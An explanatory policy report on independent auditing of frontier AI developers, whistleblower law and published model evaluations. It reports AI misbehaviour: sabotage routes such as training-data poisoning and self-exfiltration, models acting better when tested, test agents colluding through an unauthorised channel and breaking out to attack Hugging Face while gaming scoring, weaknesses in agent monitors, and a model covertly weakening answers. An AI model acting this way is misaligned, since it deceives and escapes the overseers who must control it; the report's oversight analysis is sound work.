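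METR (2025) first tried the process on a pilot report about sabotage, meaning actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March 2026 it reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had considered eight ways the model might do such harm, including poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company's control. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two main objections to Anthropic's argument.

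METR objected to Anthropic's assessment partly because the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Its other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do by itself.

METR examined that second problem more closely in its May review. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

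METR found several problems with the survey and the argument Anthropic built on it:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50 percent. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could have reported the same result.
- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify what they meant, which could have nudged them towards lower answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.
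- One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic counted that person as saying so.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a certain danger level. This may have encouraged answers that kept the model below it.
- Anthropic considered only the full automation of research. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

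METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge that one person had not directly answered the question and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it withdrew two criticisms. These corrections did not address the survey's design or the narrow focus on full automation, so METR reached the same overall verdict in both versions of its review. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people next time, word the questions neutrally and include an answer option such as "below 1 percent".

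In both reviews, METR was reassured partly by the model's record in public use. An unreleased model that a company uses internally has no such record. By the autumn of 2026 this was a practical problem, because METR was assessing how much unreleased models were speeding up Anthropic's own research.

### Investigations beyond a single report

METR (2025) planned to assess whole companies and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Its Frontier Risk Report covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals. METR has also stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

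An investigation after an accident starts from a known failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published the findings of an outside inquiry in August. The inquiry reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

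Outsiders would have struggled to learn any of this from public information, but the inquiry was small. Goyal and colleagues point out that it was the only external investigation of the breach, and that three researchers spent six days on it at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

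Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a more favourable account of what the inquiry made public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its code or prompts. The two accounts are compatible, since investigators can be open about the evidence they saw and still cover too few questions.

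### The November 2026 assessment of research acceleration

For its next large assessment, METR had much better access but produced a much less open report. It examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, their abilities could grow faster than a company or a government can respond.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

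Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. In the main analysis, the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up.

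The assessment also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to doubling its research speed.

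In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if someone acts on it in time, and METR published this judgment nearly four months after the date it concerned.

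METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redacted evidence. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

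Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. On December 4, Pip White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. In a letter of the same title sent that day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a company can withhold a secret from publication and still show it to a parliamentary committee.

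Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would meet Anthropic's concern about competitors and let someone other than METR and Anthropic check the evidence.

### Who controls publication

A developer that can veto a report can suppress bad news altogether. A redaction right is weaker because it only lets the developer remove information from the report, but removing enough can have a similar effect. METR's conclusions about research acceleration survived Anthropic's redactions, but readers have to trust METR's judgment to a degree that METR considered far from ideal.

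Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, for three reasons. AI companies could learn in detail how their competitors manage risk, which they rarely discuss in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast progress, could take part in setting safety standards. And readers could judge whether the evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

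Anthropic's worry about competitors partly conflicts with the first of these reasons. Competitors may become safer if they learn how Anthropic monitors its models, but more dangerous if they learn how it speeds up its research. Evidence about AI-driven research is especially hard to share, because others may be able to use the facts that would prove the danger to create it.

Evaluators may also be free to criticise a developer's redactions. In March 2026, METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its sabotage report and published an assessment of the removals. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the cuts balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR accepted the cuts on the whole, but noted that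 one passage marked as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself. Such criticism gives a company a reason to redact sparingly even when the evaluator cannot overrule its redactions.

Until recently, METR did not have a secure right to publish. For the review METR published in May 2026, Anthropic could redact parts of the text or veto all of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because evaluators who know about it may soften their criticism in advance.

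In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its veto over the conclusions of a team of embedded evaluators, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have this access and would publish its risk assessments. The company's stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Anthropic can still require certain redactions, and it supplies the six evaluators' equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

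OpenAI announced comparable arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can matter as much as a redaction when models change every few months.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | The developer's power over publication |
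|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Non-public documents and answers to questions | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither |
| METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | Evidence on seven agreed questions, over six days at OpenAI's offices | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Test scores for unreleased models, training measurements and interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
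| Embedded METR team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Access close to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require certain redactions |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Access within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Evaluators have quickly gained much more access, and Anthropic has given up its veto over the METR team, but control over the evidence has changed less. Embedded evaluators, who work in a company's offices on its equipment, may also come to see things as the company does. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. A country could use both, so that the outside auditors would notice if the embedded ones became too trusting.

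### Duties to be audited

METR's access has depended on companies agreeing to it, and companies can refuse. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

Companies have since pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An agreement to hire an auditor does not by itself determine what the auditor may see or publish.

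Two proposals in Congress would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. The FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would both create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Government evaluators would not need a developer's permission, but they would answer to the government.

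Existing state law requires little after an accident. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began during a test and did not trigger the duty to report.

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models should use independent outside evaluators. The code exempts models that are as safe as one already assessed,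 and developers that have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

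## What can employees reveal that auditors cannot, and how are they protected?

An outside auditor sees what a developer agrees to show, usually over a few weeks. Employees work at the developer all year, and some know which tests it dropped, which warnings managers overruled and which incidents nobody reported outside the company.

Several examples come from OpenAI. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed it. A month later the same newspaper reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. OpenAI had told its staff and its board, but not the public or the police. William Saunders told the US Senate that for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers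 at OpenAI could have used security flaws to steal its most advanced models.

An audit could easily have missed all of this, because an auditor would have had little reason to ask about India if the company had left the Indian test out of its documents. But an engineer who knows one team's work well may know nothing about the safeguards another team has built, whereas an auditor can compare evidence from across the company. Employees can also help auditors by telling them which records to ask for.

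### Reporting inside the company, to a regulator or in public

An employee who sees a danger can tell someone inside the company, tell a regulator or go public. Internal reporting is the quickest and keeps secrets within the company. The report needs to go to someone who has the power to fix the problem and played no part in causing it, and frightened employees need a way to stay anonymous.

Reporting to a regulator works only if the regulator can lawfully receive confidential material, has staff who understand it and has the power to act on it. Going public requires a press willing to publish, and usually a lawyer and another source of income. It depends most on political freedom, because the state may punish the speaker even if the employer does not. Police in Wuhan, for instance, reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus.

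One objection to encouraging reports is that many will be false alarms. Suppose staff come across 1,000 questionable practices, of which 20 are truly dangerous, and report 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. That makes 16 correct reports and 98 mistaken ones, so about one in seven is right. An internal safety team could check all 114 in private with modest effort. The same number of newspaper stories would damage the company unfairly and lead the public to ignore warnings.

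This is a good reason to start inside the company and go further only if nothing happens. But starting inside takes time, and it fails if senior managers are the problem.

### OpenAI's exit contracts and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract promising never to criticise the company. It also barred them from revealing that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the equity at stake was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

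The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said it was removing them.

The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* followed in June 2024. Its signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

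- not to ban or punish criticism of the company over risks
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation
- to let staff discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In June 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still alleged that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged current and former employees from speaking up. California later required large developers to provide anonymous internal reporting channels.

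### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) protects different employees for reporting different things. California's general whistleblower law already protected any employee who reported lawbreaking to the authorities or a manager. SB 53 expanded what employees could report by banning false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

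SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. These "covered employees" are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists.

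The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The AI model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
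- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that the law's threshold has odd results: it excludes a risk of 49 deaths, a much larger number of deaths spread over separate incidents, and a cyberattack that a person told the model to carry out. Few employees can estimate a new kind of risk precisely enough to know whether it meets the threshold, so some may stay silent.

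It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, or only part of a company's safety team. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts of the bill covered far more people, including contractors. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the final definition unprecedented. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, also find the protections too weak as written, but argue that the state could greatly strengthen them by interpreting them generously.

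Employees who do qualify get fairly strong rights in court. An employee who sues need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay a winning employee's legal fees. But LawAI notes that the state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

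Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. The channel accepts reports made in good faith, but employees need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI warns that someone who uses the channel honestly could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

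The Attorney General can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Reports stay out of public records, but the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in a reported danger when the company has broken no law.

### European law and the proposed federal law

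Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, and it also protects family members. LawAI notes that California does not protect family members. If a whistleblower loses a job, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

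A whistleblower in the EU can go straight to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who go public if an earlier report to the authorities brought no adequate response, if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

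The directive covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without technically breaking them. This helps with AI, where rules often lag behind practice. But each member state applies the directive through its own laws and courts, so an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco would struggle to benefit from it.

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI workers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which six senators from both parties introduced on May 15, would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, serious security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, staff could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill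 was still in committee in June 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office that month, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

### An example: a lawful but dangerous practice

Suppose an engineer works on the training team of a large California developer that uses an unreleased model as a coding agent on its own servers. Managers switch off the agent's monitoring at night to save money. The engineer has good reason to think the agent could escape and attack other companies' networks, causing more than $1 billion of damage. No law requires the monitoring, and the company's published safety framework does not promise it.

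If the framework did promise it, the company would be violating SB 53, and any employee could safely report the violation. As things stand, the company is breaking no law, so California's general law does not help. The danger fits SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but the training engineer may not be a covered employee. A colleague who maintains the monitoring system probably is. The engineer could ask that colleague to report the danger, but SB 53 would not clearly protect the engineer for asking.

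The engineer would be better protected in the company's New York office. LawAI explains that New York protects contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken the law. In the EU, the engineer's protection would depend largely on whether the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks applies to a model that the company has never released.

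The table shows whether each law would protect someone who reported the practice to the authorities.

| Law | Training engineer | Monitoring engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | No | No | No |
| SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk | Uncertain | Probably | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
| New York's whistleblower law, for people who work there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
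| EU Whistleblower Directive, for people who work there | Only if the practice breaches the AI Act | Only if the practice breaches the AI Act | Only if the practice breaches the AI Act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the American laws in the table would protect an engineer who took the story to a newspaper instead.

### The departures of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

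The best-known warnings of 2026 came from people who resigned before going public. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, though not fake, and argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

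Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, but senior people at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and also published a plan to keep building.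 PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that slowing down by a year or two, and using the time for alignment work, could greatly reduce the risk.

Before resigning, David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he called the company's culture "broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI guarantees periodic failures by releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, and that those failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy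 airports, with several layers of protection against human error. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was strengthening the security of its test environments, improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. It did not address Robinson's point about the staff's lack of experience in other dangerous industries.

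Neither Coxon nor Robinson revealed a hidden incident. Coxon mostly gave his judgement of where competition was leading, and an outside expert could have made the same argument with less credibility. The equity he gave up made his warning harder to dismiss as a marketing stunt, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. Outsiders learned more from Robinson's account, because auditors who review a risk report learn little about whom the company hires or how rushed its staff are. He also gave a reason internal reporting can fail even when nobody retaliates. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes.

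Coxon's warnings had 169 million views within days, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. But a researcher who resigns can no longer see what the company is doing.

### Leaked secrets

Companies also have good reason to fear that employees will leak secrets. An employee who copies security plans or research methods to prove a danger could help thieves or less careful competitors.

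In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers whom it accused of breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not revealed what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers exposed a danger, put a secret at risk, or did both.

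SB 53 would not have protected them for sharing it with an outside safety organisation, because the law does not cover reports to one. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had called for an independent expert organisation that could receive such reports. If it had a duty of confidentiality, employees could get an outside opinion without making secrets public.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

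Research on corporate fraud provides better evidence on how much insiders matter. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7 percent. Employees therefore exposed more cases than auditors did, but most cases came to light in other ways.

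Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards, which SB 53 does not offer, seemed to make employees more likely to come forward. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

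These figures probably overstate how well whistleblowing would work for AI. Fraud is illegal and leaves records, whereas an engineer who fears a catastrophe usually has to argue from uncertain evidence about something that has not happened yet. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, and the same researchers later estimated that about two thirds of corporate frauds go undetected.

Encouraging reports could also make staff talk less freely. People who fear that a colleague will report them may stop putting doubts in writing, and managers may tell fewer people about incidents, so employees and auditors would both learn less. SB 53's high threshold limits this problem, since an engineer's passing doubt about a test is not evidence of a specific and substantial danger. LawAI also sees an incentive for companies to be more open with staff, because employees who know that the company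 has already reported an incident have less reason to go to the Attorney General themselves.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that American public companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. Perhaps reporting prevented trouble, or perhaps well-run companies made their staff more willing to report. Either way, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent internal reporting seriously damages a company.

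## What is gained and risked by publishing evaluations and letting experts criticise them?

If METR misreads evidence that only METR and the developer have seen, probably nobody will notice. When a developer publishes its tests, anyone with the right skills can look for mistakes, including people the developer would never have hired. Developers publish mostly in system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, is 319 pages long.

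### What outsiders do with published results

Outsiders can repeat a company's test and get a different result. The Alignment Forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Better elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, raised the score ten times as much as the newer model did. Meta also elicited its model poorly on some hacking tests. When other researchers redid them, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

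Careful readers also find plain mistakes. The LessWrong post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* describes a chart in another Anthropic system card that gave the company's newest model a "dishonesty rate" of 80 percent, the worst of any model shown. The chart's title suggested that it showed honesty instead. An older Claude model, asked to look for problems in the document's charts, flagged the same one. AI tools like this make it practical for one person to check a document of several hundred pages.

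Anthropic lists corrections at the front of each system card. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected its summary of an outside evaluator's findings. A correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 was more serious. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, when it had also used public test questions. The scores came from a separate set of questions that the model had not trained on. Anthropic did not record who found these mistakes, so outside critics may not have found them.

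### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows more clearly what criticism can achieve. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. In a paragraph of the system card, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests for help developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The company wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might have weaker safeguards.

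Researchers found the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's.

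The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, and on June 11 it revised the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, now describes a safeguard that sends flagged requests in Anthropic's apps to an older model and notifies the user. The card's list of corrections records the change. The episode took two days, compared with nine weeks for METR's review of a single section of a risk report.

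The reversal improved honesty more clearly than it improved safety. Hidden limits could have misled independent testers measuring how well Fable 5 could build AI systems, because they would not have known whether a poor answer reflected the model's ability or Anthropic's policy. But when limits are visible, a reckless developer also knows when to try another route. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

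The critics also depended on Anthropic's candour. If the company had left the paragraph out, users might have taken months to notice that some answers were worse. A company that suffers for an honest disclosure has a reason to disclose less next time, unless the law requires it and its competitors to publish the same things.

### How much can readers check?

Most published results are hard to check. In September 2026 OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model in a blog post with a table of test scores, then changed some of them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies to show that the model's reported hallucination rate (how often it made things up) began at 4.2 percent, fell to 2 percent a few hours later and returned to 4.2 percent the next day. A rival Anthropic model's score on a mathematics test went from 87.8 percent to 78 percent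 and then to 83 percent.

OpenAI replied that scores vary by a few points with the version and settings, and that it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that criticism led OpenAI to restore the original hallucination rate. But readers had no easy way to judge OpenAI's explanation. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

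If the test had 500 questions, 4.2 percent means 21 errors, and allowing for chance, the model's true error rate could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 6.3 percent. A result of 2 percent would give a range of about 1.1 to 3.6 percent, so the two ranges overlap. With 5,000 questions, the ranges would be about 3.7 to 4.8 percent and 1.6 to 2.4 percent, so the two results would clearly differ. ISED recommends that evaluators publish such ranges with almost every score.

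Missing details are normal across the field. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of cases, the report left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a test, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. Most of these models are not at the frontier, but frontier developers have similar problems. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest results, partly because Anthropic had used its own private testing tools. At that point outsiders could not use the models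 at all, because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut them down worldwide.

### What must developers publish?

Until recently, developers published system cards voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to have a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. For models they use only internally, they report the risks to a state emergency office, not to the public.

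New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The EU's code of practice relies more on officials. Companies that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The office may therefore know a good deal that independent experts never see.

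None of these rules guarantees that outsiders can repeat a test. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a short summary of its results without the test questions or settings.

### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for sharing information.

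| Company | Overall | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

The experts rated the three leading companies higher on information sharing than overall, so they consider these companies more open about their safety work than good at it. They also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company. These findings date from before Anthropic and OpenAI announced embedded evaluators in the autumn.

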